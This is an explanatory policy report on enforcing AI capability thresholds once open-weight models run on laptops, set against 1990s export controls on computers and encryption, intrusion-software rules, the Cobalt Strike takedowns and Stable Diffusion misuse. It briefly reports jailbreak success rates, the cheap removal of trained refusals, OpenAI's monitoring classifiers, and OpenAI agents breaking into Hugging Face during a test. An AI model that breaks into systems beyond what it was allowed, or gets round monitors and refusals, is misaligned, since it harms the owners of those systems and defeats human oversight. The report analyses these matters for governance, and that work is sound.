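# Enforcing AI capability red lines when the models run on consumer hardware

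## What a red line is, and what changes when the model fits on a laptop

An AI red line is a limit that no AI system or user may cross, whatever the benefit. When the limit concerns ability, developers call it a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous skill that a model must not have or must not be released with. The usual example is giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, and another is breaking into well-defended computer networks without human guidance. AI companies and governments have written down many such thresholds since 2023, and they expect most enforcement to happen on the developer's own servers, where the company can see requests and refuse them. But some models don't need those servers. Anyone can download them, and the smaller ones run on a laptop without an internet connection.

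### Where the thresholds come from

Writers usually divide red lines into limits on uses and limits on behaviours. A ban on a use, such as mass surveillance, binds whoever deploys the system, even though the system may well be capable of it, while a ban on a behaviour binds the designer, who has to build a model that refuses to help anyone make a bioweapon, for example. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, whose contributors include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, expects governments to police uses mostly after the fact, through penalties, and behaviours partly beforehand, through licensing, certification or design rules. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, puts the burden of proof on the developer before deployment because fines cannot deter an irreversible loss of control. Capability thresholds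 are also preventive, since they concern what a model could do for someone, even if no one has asked yet.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first version of its thresholds in September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Each undertook to publish a safety framework stating when severe risks, without adequate mitigation, would be "deemed intolerable". According to the UK government, the companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, and the UK government gave biological and chemical weapons as examples. In the meantime, each company set its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*,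 METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found capability thresholds in the policies of nine developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

The most fully documented threshold for cyberattacks is the one OpenAI calls Critical in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches it if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it would halt development of any such model until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it announced that its model Astra had crossed the threshold. In tests, Astra had built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying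 computer as soon as the browser opened a web page. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later behind stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was by then revising the framework. In practice, this red line worked as a condition on release, because OpenAI delayed the model, added safeguards and then sold it.

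The biological counterpart in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential and to use it. It crosses the second, higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, if it can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. For the first threshold, Anthropic plans to use classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and security against theft of the model. Nearly all of these measures depend on the model staying on machines that Anthropic controls.

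Neither threshold is easy to measure. The World Economic Forum's contributors want a red line to be clear, obviously justified and universal. They concede that a red line on advice about weapons of mass destruction isn't clear, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user already knows and intends. Anthropic likewise declines to say in highly specific detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

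The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the United Nations in September 2025, was an attempt to turn these company rules into international ones. Its signatories, now more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations, asked governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The organisers endorse no particular line, but one of their examples is close to the laptop case. It would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of cyberoffensive agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Developers of downloadable models have joined both efforts, including the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments and later, under its new name Z.ai, the Call. The organisers look to a treaty, national licensing and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency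 for enforcement. All three would act on companies and would not reach a person who already has the file.

### What it takes to run a model at home

A language model is a large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called parameters or weights, and they hold what the model has learned. To run the model, a computer loads them into memory and uses them in arithmetic to produce each piece of text. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file and users access the model over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can download, run and modify it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids the more familiar term "open source" because developers of such models often withhold the training data and code, which outsiders would need to rebuild the model from scratch.

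Whether a computer can run a model depends first on memory. A model's size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits that store each one, divided by eight. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. A model with 28 billion parameters, about the size of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, therefore needs 28 billion × 16 ÷ 8 bytes, or 56 gigabytes (GB), which is more than a gaming graphics card holds.

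Quantization shrinks the model by storing each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to four reduces the number of possible values from 65,536 to 16, so the software rounds each parameter to one of 16 levels and keeps a scaling factor for each small group of parameters. The model loses some quality, but its size falls to about 14 GB, plus a few more for the scaling factors and the text being processed. It then fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory or a laptop with 32 GB.

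The same calculation shows that the largest open-weight models need more memory than ordinary buyers have. A model with 743 billion parameters needs about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits, which would take nineteen data-centre processors with 80 GB each. At 4 bits it still needs about 372 GB. Apple began selling a desktop computer with up to 512 GB in 2025, so a determined and wealthy hobbyist could load the 4-bit version, but it is too large for a laptop.

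Many large models use a design called mixture of experts, which divides most of the parameters into blocks and sends each fragment of text through only a few of them. This takes far less arithmetic than using every parameter. But the choice of blocks changes from one fragment to the next, so the machine must still store all the parameters where it can reach them quickly.

### What ends at release

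A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can still control the model after the public starts using it. It can monitor what the model does. OpenAI runs classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop any task that looks unauthorised, and Constantin put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. A developer can also give customers different levels of access, or ban them. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

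Repair matters as much, because safeguards on closed models fail too. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, so some attempts evidently still succeed against the model alone. When testers find a jailbreak that works, the company can change the model or the filters around it, and every user gets the corrected version at once. As a last resort, the company can withdraw the model. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, the company deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role, Fortune (2026) reported.

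Publishing the weights ends all of this. The developer can no longer see prompts or close accounts. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", since people can copy and redistribute the file indefinitely. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that halting downloads of a dangerous model can slow its spread, but agrees that no one can roll the release back. Licence terms do little to replace the lost controls. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its models were used for Chinese military purposes.

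The refusals trained into a model are copied with the file, but they offer little protection against a determined user, because anyone who has the weights can remove them quickly and cheaply. The UK AI Security Institute therefore recommends that, before openly releasing a model, developers test it in the worst condition a hostile user could put it in.

A developer can still sell access to a closed model that crosses a capability threshold, as happened with Astra, because safeguards limit what the public can do with it. Developers can't rely on those safeguards once a model's weights are public, so an open-weight model's capabilities have to stay below the threshold. Stealing the weights has the same effect as publishing them, which is why Anthropic's thresholds call for protecting the weights as well as limiting what users may ask.

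### Six points at which a limit could hold

Someone could enforce a limit at six points: training, release, hosting, the device, use, and the harm itself. A model small enough to run on a laptop weakens enforcement at training, hosting, the device and use.

*Training.* The largest models are trained in data centres full of specialised chips, which governments can find and measure. Compute thresholds, which impose legal duties once training passes a set amount of arithmetic, depend on this. A small model takes far less arithmetic to train, and its developer can make it more capable by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger model. The small model may then be dangerous and still fall below a threshold that legislators set for the largest models. A willing developer can still do a lot at this stage. The UK institute's researchers rank filtering dangerous material out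 of the training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models.

Hardly anyone owns a machine that holds 372 GB of weights, so most people who want to use a very large open-weight model will rent access from a cloud company. That company can keep records and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does. Someone who runs a smaller model on a laptop deals with a host only once, when downloading it. Hugging Face, the main public repository, can take a file down, but a 14 GB model fits on a cheap memory stick, so people can still share copies.

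A few firms sell the chips that data centres use, and governments can license those sales. Enormous numbers of laptops and gaming cards are already in private hands, and their makers did not build them to check which AI model they run.

Red lines on how a model is used can't be enforced at all on a private laptop. The World Economic Forum's contributors propose continuous monitoring and an automatic shutdown when the monitor detects a violation, but the laptop's owner would have to install both and could delete both.

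*Release* holds up better, because publication is still a decision that an identifiable developer makes on a particular day. But every capable developer has to decide the same way, and Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. One careless release can also lead later developers to relax their standards, because companies' own rules take competitors into account. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what is already available, and treats that risk as probably low if other public models are similarly capable and poorly guarded. Google also allows itself to publish the weights of a model past a threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its full safety recommendations regardless of what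 competitors do.

Defenders can still work to prevent *the harm itself*, whatever computer the attacker used. Software makers can patch flaws, and suppliers of laboratory materials can check their customers. These measures protect better against some dangers than others. Someone with instructions for a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which leave traces, but a working exploit may require only an internet connection to use.

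### What a limit would cost

Open weights have benefits that any of these limits would reduce. The UK institute's researchers, who spend most of their article on the dangers, call open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI". Outsiders can inspect and attack the models to find their faults, and open weights reduce a few large companies' control over the market. Özcan and colleagues cite nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They admit that direct evidence of economic benefit is thin and argue partly by analogy with open-source software.

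A doctor or lawyer who runs a model at home can use it without sending confidential papers to another company, and no supplier can raise the price or cut off the service. Security researchers also benefit, because OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work, and a defender outside its group of approved testers can use an open-weight model without asking permission. The burden of a limit also depends on where it is applied. If a developer withholds one model, the public can still use others, but a check inside the device would affect every laptop owner, including those who only wanted to keep their files private.

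## Export limits on fast computers and strong encryption in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States set numerical limits on exports of two technologies with both civilian and military uses. One limit applied to the speed of computers, and the other to the length of the key needed to read messages scrambled by encryption software. Anyone inside the country could still buy the fastest computers and strongest encryption software on the market. Within about ten years, desktop computers were faster than the export limit allowed, and enough of them linked together could break the permitted encryption.

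### How the government measured a computer

Until the mid-1980s an American company needed approval from the Commerce Department to sell almost any computer to a communist country. The personal computer made this impractical. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study commissioned by the US government, recounts that factories around the world were making millions of small machines and selling them through countless dealers. In January 1985 the department lifted controls on the first of these machines, including the IBM PC-XT, and from then on it needed a way to decide which computers to keep controlling.

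At first, officials in the United States and Japan, the two countries that made supercomputers, kept a list of the ten or so fastest models. In 1990 the Western allies adopted a formula instead. It gave each computer a score, called its composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter took the processor's arithmetic speed and adjusted it for the length of the numbers, so that an operation on 64-bit numbers counted in full and one on 32-bit numbers counted as two-thirds. For a machine with several processors, the exporter added up their scores, usually with a discount for each one after the first. The score depended only on the hardware, so anyone with the specifications could calculate it without knowing what the buyer meant to run.

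In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed to require special safeguards, such as round-the-clock surveillance, on exports of computers faster than 195 MTOPS. The Clinton administration raised that threshold in 1994 and sorted countries into four tiers in 1996. Exports to Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, needed no licences, while sales to tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea were practically impossible. Most of the later argument concerned tier 3, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, gives most of the dates and figures below.

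| Date | Limit in MTOPS | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | US definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | US definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Tier 3 buyers |
| August 1999 | 12,300 civilian; military limit to rise to 6,500 in early 2000 | Tier 3 buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Tier 3 buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All tier 3 buyers |
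| January 2001 | 85,000 | All tier 3 buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All tier 3 buyers |

In *Export Controls* (2002), Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), counted seven revisions since 1993 to the speed threshold for restricting computer exports. GAO reported that these had raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold, with most of the increase in the previous two years.

### The lower bound of controllability

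Goodman and colleagues wrote their study while the government was deciding on the 1996 limits, and they wanted to replace bargaining between agencies and computer makers with a repeatable test. They began from three premises: some dangerous work needs a fast computer, some adversaries are capable of doing that work, and there is a practical way to keep the computers from them. If any of these is false, the export control has no purpose or no effect.

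The third premise determines the test's first number, the lower bound of controllability. This is the speed of the most powerful computer that governments can't realistically keep from a determined buyer, or of the best machine the adversary already has, whichever is higher. To estimate it, Goodman and colleagues looked at how many units of a computer model its maker had sold, how large and expensive it was, how many dealers carried it and how easily the owner could upgrade it. They assumed that a computer model becomes uncontrollable about two years after it goes on sale.

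To find the second number, the researchers asked people who designed weapons or ran military systems how powerful a computer they needed, at minimum, to do that work usefully. A limit is worth keeping only if it lies between the two numbers. A limit below the lower bound creates paperwork for exporters without keeping the computers from adversaries, and one above the upper bound allows the export of computers powerful enough for the dangerous work.

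In mid-1995 there was still a gap between the lower bound, at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and the first large group of military research tasks above it, which began at about 7,000. A second group, which included battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. But Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. The computing power that a given task needs also tends to fall as people find better algorithms. New and more demanding tasks might reopen the gap, so the researchers recommended recalculating the lower bound and the tasks' requirements at least once a year.

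They also found that the limit no longer protected what it was meant to protect. Most of the military uses they examined could run on computers that nobody could control, including the basic work of designing a working nuclear weapon. McLoughlin and Fergusson add that the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules.

The government relied heavily on the study, but GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found no empirical evidence for the study's claim that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were beyond control. The study's figure for how many units were too many to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. The researchers had also not assessed what China or Russia could do with the computers, because the government did not collect the data. When GAO's auditors checked foreign suppliers themselves, they found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from them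 without restrictions. The case for abandoning controls at that level therefore rested mainly on American machines being diverted abroad. Some were diverted, and in 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid $8.5 million over 17 computers that had gone to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Officials could not explain why they had set the military limit at 2,000 MTOPS, well below the level described as uncontrollable in their own study.

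### The Power Mac G4

On 31 August 1999 Apple (1999) introduced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for publishers and designers, as the first personal computer to exceed a billion floating-point operations per second. The 450 MHz version scored 2,775 MTOPS, according to TechJunkie. That was fourteen times the government's 1992 threshold for a supercomputer. Steve Jobs, who ran Apple, announced that the company was "prohibited from exporting it to over 50 nations worldwide". Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40* quotes him alongside an advertisement calling Pentium PCs harmless.

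The export rules, which Apple used in its advertising, were milder than Jobs made out. Four weeks earlier, a notice in the Federal Register (1999) had raised the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 to 12,300 MTOPS with immediate effect, well above the G4's speed. From 2,000 MTOPS upwards, military buyers still needed a licence, and a 1997 law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department of any sale to a tier 3 country and wait ten days for objections. President Clinton had already moved to raise both thresholds to 6,500, but the same law delayed the change for about six months after his report to Congress. Until late January 2000, Apple therefore had to notify the government before shipping a desktop computer to a design studio in Shanghai.

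*Testimony* (1999), by the Wisconsin Project, a group that works against the spread of weapons, defends the lower level. It credits the notification rule with stopping several dangerous exports at little cost to industry, and predicts that a higher level would send hundreds of American computers into foreign weapons programmes. Goodman and colleagues also thought that a limit near the lower bound could usefully trigger closer review of individual sales, even if it could not deny anyone the computing power. But such a trigger needs a seller who knows the buyer and reports the sale, and it becomes unworkable when shops sell the product by the thousand.

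### Clusters and the end of MTOPS

Buyers could also get around the limit by linking slower computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system ineffective because it controlled computers one at a time. The tier 3 limit was then 28,000 MTOPS, but laboratories had used ordinary, unlicensed computers to build clusters that reached about 70,000. One of the clusters GAO pictured was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

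American officials disagreed about how well clusters could replace high-performance computers. Those at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, told the auditors that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software the staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. Some calculations also ran poorly on clusters because they required processors to exchange data constantly. The State Department nevertheless argued in 2002 that clusters had made effective control impossible. A Defense Department analysis from the previous October had concluded that clusters did not match a stand-alone high-performance computer.

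The last increase in the MTOPS limit, to 190,000, came before computers of that speed were widely available. The administration justified it in December 2001 by saying that ten companies would soon be selling servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, which together came close to that speed. GAO asked all ten in 2002 and found that only Unisys was making one. Commerce officials said they had not formally studied foreign supply because the industry had made its case informally. GAO also noted that countries of concern had struggled to build machines of this class themselves. Faster chips would eventually have overtaken any fixed limit, but part of the thousandfold rise came from the government accepting exporters' forecasts.

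By 2004, McLoughlin and Fergusson report, most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. The formula had also begun to overrate some cheap processors. Chip makers had added circuits for video and sound that performed many short operations at once, which could as much as double a processor's score. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), from the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, therefore replaced MTOPS in April of that year. The new formula counted only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more and multiplied the result by 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind in traditional supercomputers, and by 0.3 for all others.

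The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A machine built from ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 trillion unweighted operations per second (0.75 ÷ 0.3), and a vector machine at about 0.83 trillion. This put the limit well above consumer products and kept the control on a small class of expensive systems. But GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) lists 29 computers that the government had licensed under strict conditions since 2002, and all but one of them could now go to China, India or Russia without a licence.

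### Forty bits against fifty-six

An encryption key is a string of bits, so its length is an exact number. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try one key after another until the message becomes readable. A one-bit key has two possible values, and each further bit doubles the total because every existing key can now end in either 0 or 1. A key of n bits therefore has 2ⁿ possible values.

Until the end of 1996 the State Department legally classed encryption software as a munition, along with tanks and missiles. From 1992 it let companies export mass-market programs with little delay if the key was no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion keys. The American government's civilian standard, DES, used 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys, or 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many to search.

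In January 1997 RSA Data Security, a company that sold encryption and opposed the export limits, published encrypted messages and offered prizes for decrypting them. Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke the 40-bit message in three and a half hours, using about 250 of the university's workstations. He tested about 100 billion keys an hour. At that rate a full search of 56-bit keys would have taken 82 years.

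Rocke Verser, a programmer in Colorado, organised thousands of volunteers over the internet to search for the DES key on their idle computers. They found it in June 1997, after 96 days, having tried about a quarter of the possible keys. The computer that found it was an ordinary office desktop for the time, with a 90 MHz Pentium processor and 16 megabytes of memory.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wanted to show that one organisation could do the same alone. It spent less than $250,000 on a machine with more than 1,800 purpose-built chips that together tested about 90 billion keys a second. In July 1998 the machine found a DES key in 56 hours. It could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. Trying every 128-bit key, a length Americans could already use within the United States, would have taken roughly 10²⁰ years at the same speed.

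The government slowly relaxed its limits on encryption exports. At the end of 1996 it moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department and offered licences for 56-bit products to companies that promised to build in key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. It dropped that condition at the end of 1998. By then a private group had broken a 56-bit key in less than three days.

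Each bit added to an encryption key doubles the attacker's work but adds almost none for the user, so it was hard to find a key length that suited everyone. A key short enough for the National Security Agency (NSA) to break would soon be short enough for a university or a criminal to break. In 1996, IBM's Lotus subsidiary tried to give the NSA access without making messages easier for others to read. The international version of its Notes program used 64-bit keys but attached 24 of the bits to each message in a form that only the NSA could read, so the agency had to search only 40 bits while other attackers had to search all 64. Foreign customers, including governments, were unhappy when they learned how it worked.

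### PGP and the courts

These limits were designed for encryption from companies that would apply for a licence. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, finished a program for encrypting e-mail called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and gave it away. Others posted it on the internet, and copies soon appeared abroad. The 1992 version, which Zimmermann developed with volunteers in several countries, used a Swiss cipher with 128-bit keys.

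Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. Zimmermann faced a serious threat of prison, but people kept using and improving the program throughout. In 1995, MIT Press published the source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed matter. When a later version appeared in 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned about 6,000 printed pages and rebuilt the program from them, without anyone exporting a file.

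The exemption for paper became a problem for the government in court. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, along with a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled two to one in his favour in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations, and that a licence requirement with no firm deadlines or court review was a prior restraint on speech. It did not decide whether the machine-readable version of a program, which people don't ordinarily read, would have the same protection.

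Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department decided that he could export a printed chapter containing such code but would need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form. A trial judge sided with the government in 1998, reasoning that the code was mostly functional rather than expressive. In April 2000 the appeals court reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It also said that courts should weigh what the code can do, including its effect on national security, in deciding how much regulation the Constitution allows.

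Neither decision struck down the export rules permanently. The California court withdrew its opinion in September 1999 to rehear the case with more judges, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption of any key length to most of the world after a single technical review. People who published source code freely online only had to tell the government where it was. Commercial pressure was probably at least as important as the lawsuits. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them with strong ciphers. In the terms Goodman and colleagues had used for computers, 128-bit encryption was below the lower bound of controllability.

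### What the controls achieved

Both controls delayed the spread of the technology they covered. Goodman and colleagues judged that the computer controls had worked beyond reasonable expectations during the Cold War, when there were few suppliers or machines, and that adversaries seldom acquired Western supercomputers covertly. The record after 1996 is weaker. GAO found that the Commerce Department issued 395 licences for computers in 1995 and 42 in 1997, largely because most sales no longer needed one. Inspectors who visited a computer after its sale could confirm where it was, but not what the owner did with it. China refused such visits until 1998, and by January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 inspections.

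The encryption controls affected ordinary products more than determined adversaries. Anyone who wanted strong encryption could get PGP, but most people used whatever came with their software. Netscape, the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, came in a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for the rest of the world, and many Americans ended up with the weaker one because it was easier to download. In a 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, the US National Research Council concluded that the rules were also holding back security at home, since companies disliked making two versions of their products. Weak defaults were still a success for an intelligence agency that reads foreign traffic in bulk, and they may have been the main purpose of the controls.

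The weak keys outlasted the policy by fifteen years. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the 512-bit "export-grade" public keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them. Breaking such a key means factoring a large number rather than trying every key, and by then this cost about $100 in rented computing. The flaw, known as FREAK, exposed people whom export controls had never targeted.

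### Where the comparison with model weights fails

Part of this history applies quite directly to AI models. Goodman and colleagues expected the computing power needed for a given task to fall while the power of uncontrollable machines rose, and quantization and distillation likewise reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs. As with PGP, nobody can recall the copies of a model's weights.

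A published model, though, spreads beyond control within hours, while a new computer took about two years because factories had to build each one and dealers had to sell it. Officials therefore can't rely on yearly revisions to a limit on weights, since a single release can raise the lower bound past it overnight. However, only a developer with a sufficiently capable model can make such a release, whereas every chip maker put pressure on the MTOPS limits at once.

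Weights are also much harder to recreate than encryption. A competent programmer can write a strong cipher from a published description of a few pages, which is why controls on PGP could do so little. Nobody can write out a model's parameters from a description of how it works, and training a new model to match takes data, skill and a great deal of computing. Printing the weights in a book, as was done with PGP's source code, would also fail, because a 14 GB model would fill about 5.6 million pages at two characters per byte and 5,000 characters a page. A developer that keeps its weights secret can therefore make its model hard for others to obtain, which Zimmermann could not have done for strong encryption by withholding PGP.

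This difference also weakens the legal comparison. The judges in *Bernstein* and *Junger* protected source code because people read it and learn from it. No one reads billions of parameters that way, but opponents of limits on open weights were again making free-speech arguments in 2026.

Regulators in the 1990s could measure what they were limiting. A product's specifications listed its key length, and an engineer could calculate a computer's MTOPS score in an afternoon, although the score was a poor predictor of military usefulness. AI capability thresholds have no comparably exact measure. Limits on key length made law-abiding customers less safe, because encryption mostly protects the person who uses it. The case for limiting a model that can break into computer networks is stronger, because the people it endangers are usually not the ones running it.

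Finally, both sets of controls were meant only to keep the technology from foreigners. An American could buy a Power Mac G4 or run PGP at home without permission. A red line on what any private person may run would have to apply to domestic users too, which these controls never attempted.

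## Attack tools and image generators on home computers, 2013 to 2026

The export controls of the 1990s applied when a product crossed a border. Since 2013, governments and companies have also tried to limit two kinds of software because of what people do with it: programs for breaking into computers, and image generators adapted to produce sexual images of children. Both run on home computers, and anyone with a copy can pass it on. Nobody has managed to recall the copies in circulation. Successful enforcement has reached companies, servers, websites and individual offenders.

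### Export controls on intrusion software

In 2011 and 2012, activists and researchers found that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 states that coordinated export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, responded in December 2013 by adding "intrusion software" to its common list. The members defined it as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to extract or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside.

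The members controlled the products used to generate, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge needed to develop it. They did not control the intrusion software itself, because a victim who carried an infected phone abroad would then have been an exporter.

Security researchers objected most strongly to the control on knowledge. A researcher who finds a flaw usually writes an exploit, a short program that proves the flaw is real, and sends it with an explanation to the software's maker. If the maker is in another country, the explanation counts as an export of knowledge about developing intrusion software. The computer scientist Sergey Bratus and three colleagues pointed out in 2014 that ordinary defensive tools also change how a running program behaves, so the definition of intrusion software described common engineering techniques as well as spyware.

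The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015 and received more than 260 comments, nearly all of them critical. Google expected to need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of export licences to keep reporting and fixing flaws. That autumn HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because its lawyers could not work out how contestants could legally hand over their exploits.

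The department dropped the draft, and American officials renegotiated with the other members. In December 2017 the group exempted information exchanged to report a flaw or respond to an attack. It also narrowed the phrase about operating or communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". The American rule took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. It lets companies send most of these products to most countries without a licence, unless they have reason to know that someone will use the products to break into systems without permission.

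The controls had some effect on the spyware companies that had prompted them. Italy withdrew a general export licence from the Milan firm Hacking Team in 2016, and in 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four former managers of the FinFisher group over an unlicensed sale to Turkey. These firms had offices, contracts and customers. But the Wassenaar list exempts software in the public domain, so the controls never covered attack tools published for anyone to download. A control with the same exemption could stop a company from selling a specialised hacking model to a foreign police force, but it wouldn't apply to an open-weight model.

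### The campaign against unlicensed Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that hired testers use to attack a company's network as a skilled intruder would and find its weak points. The tester plants a small program on the target's machines, and this program connects to the tester's control server and waits for orders. Fortra, the American company that owns Cobalt Strike, checks customers before selling to them. Criminals got round this by removing the licence check from copies they had obtained and sharing these "cracked" versions. SecurityWeek reports that state-sponsored groups also used the tool. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

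On 31 March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which hospitals share warnings about attacks, to disrupt the servers and web domains that the criminals used. The three based their case partly on copyright, because the cracked copies contained Fortra's and Microsoft's code. This meant they could ask hosting companies to disconnect a server for running an unlicensed copy, without having to prove each break-in.

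Police forces joined in the following year. In an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency, they reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries. The providers took down 593 of them, or 86%, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. By March 2025 the companies had also seized more than 200 domains and redirected their traffic, which cut criminals off from the machines they had infected. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) adds that, by then, an unlicensed server in the United States stayed online for less than a week after its discovery. Fortra attributed the faster removals largely to software that identified the servers and automatically notified hosting providers.

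The 80% in Fortra's title refers to the number of unauthorised copies observed in use each day, according to ITPro. Fortra could count copies whose control servers appeared on the internet, but not those sitting unused on someone's disk. The figure is also the company's own, and misuse of one product can fall without a fall in attacks. Some criminals had begun to move to other tools by 2022, including Sliver, a free open-source program with similar functions and no licence to violate.

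The campaign also had legal and technical limits. Fortra told Cybersecurity Dive that the seized domains were "generally under U.S. jurisdiction", because the orders came from American courts. Cybersecurity Dive also notes that a company's security staff can struggle to tell a criminal's use of Cobalt Strike from an authorised test. Licensing made this easier, because Fortra knew who its customers were and which versions it had sold them. In November 2022 Google published detection rules for 34 cracked versions, choosing older releases so the rules would not flag paying customers who kept their software up to date.

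Even so, this is the best reported result against a harmful program already in wide circulation. The result depended on the control server, because a criminal could keep a cracked copy at home indefinitely but had to connect it to the internet to attack anyone, and each connection left something for investigators to find.

### Stable Diffusion and the sites that host its variants

In August 2022, the London company Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures. The model has about a billion parameters, fits in a file of roughly 4 GB and runs on a gaming graphics card with less than 10 GB of memory. Its only built-in safeguard was a separate program that blanked out sexual pictures after the model made them, and users could switch that program off with a small change to the code. Hobbyists soon learned to train the model further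 on home computers, or to make small add-on files that let it reproduce a new style or a particular person's face.

Some people used the same methods to make sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and has it removed, examined a month of posts on one dark-web forum in autumn 2023. It found 20,254 AI-generated images, selected the 11,108 most likely to be criminal, and judged that 2,978 of these broke British law.

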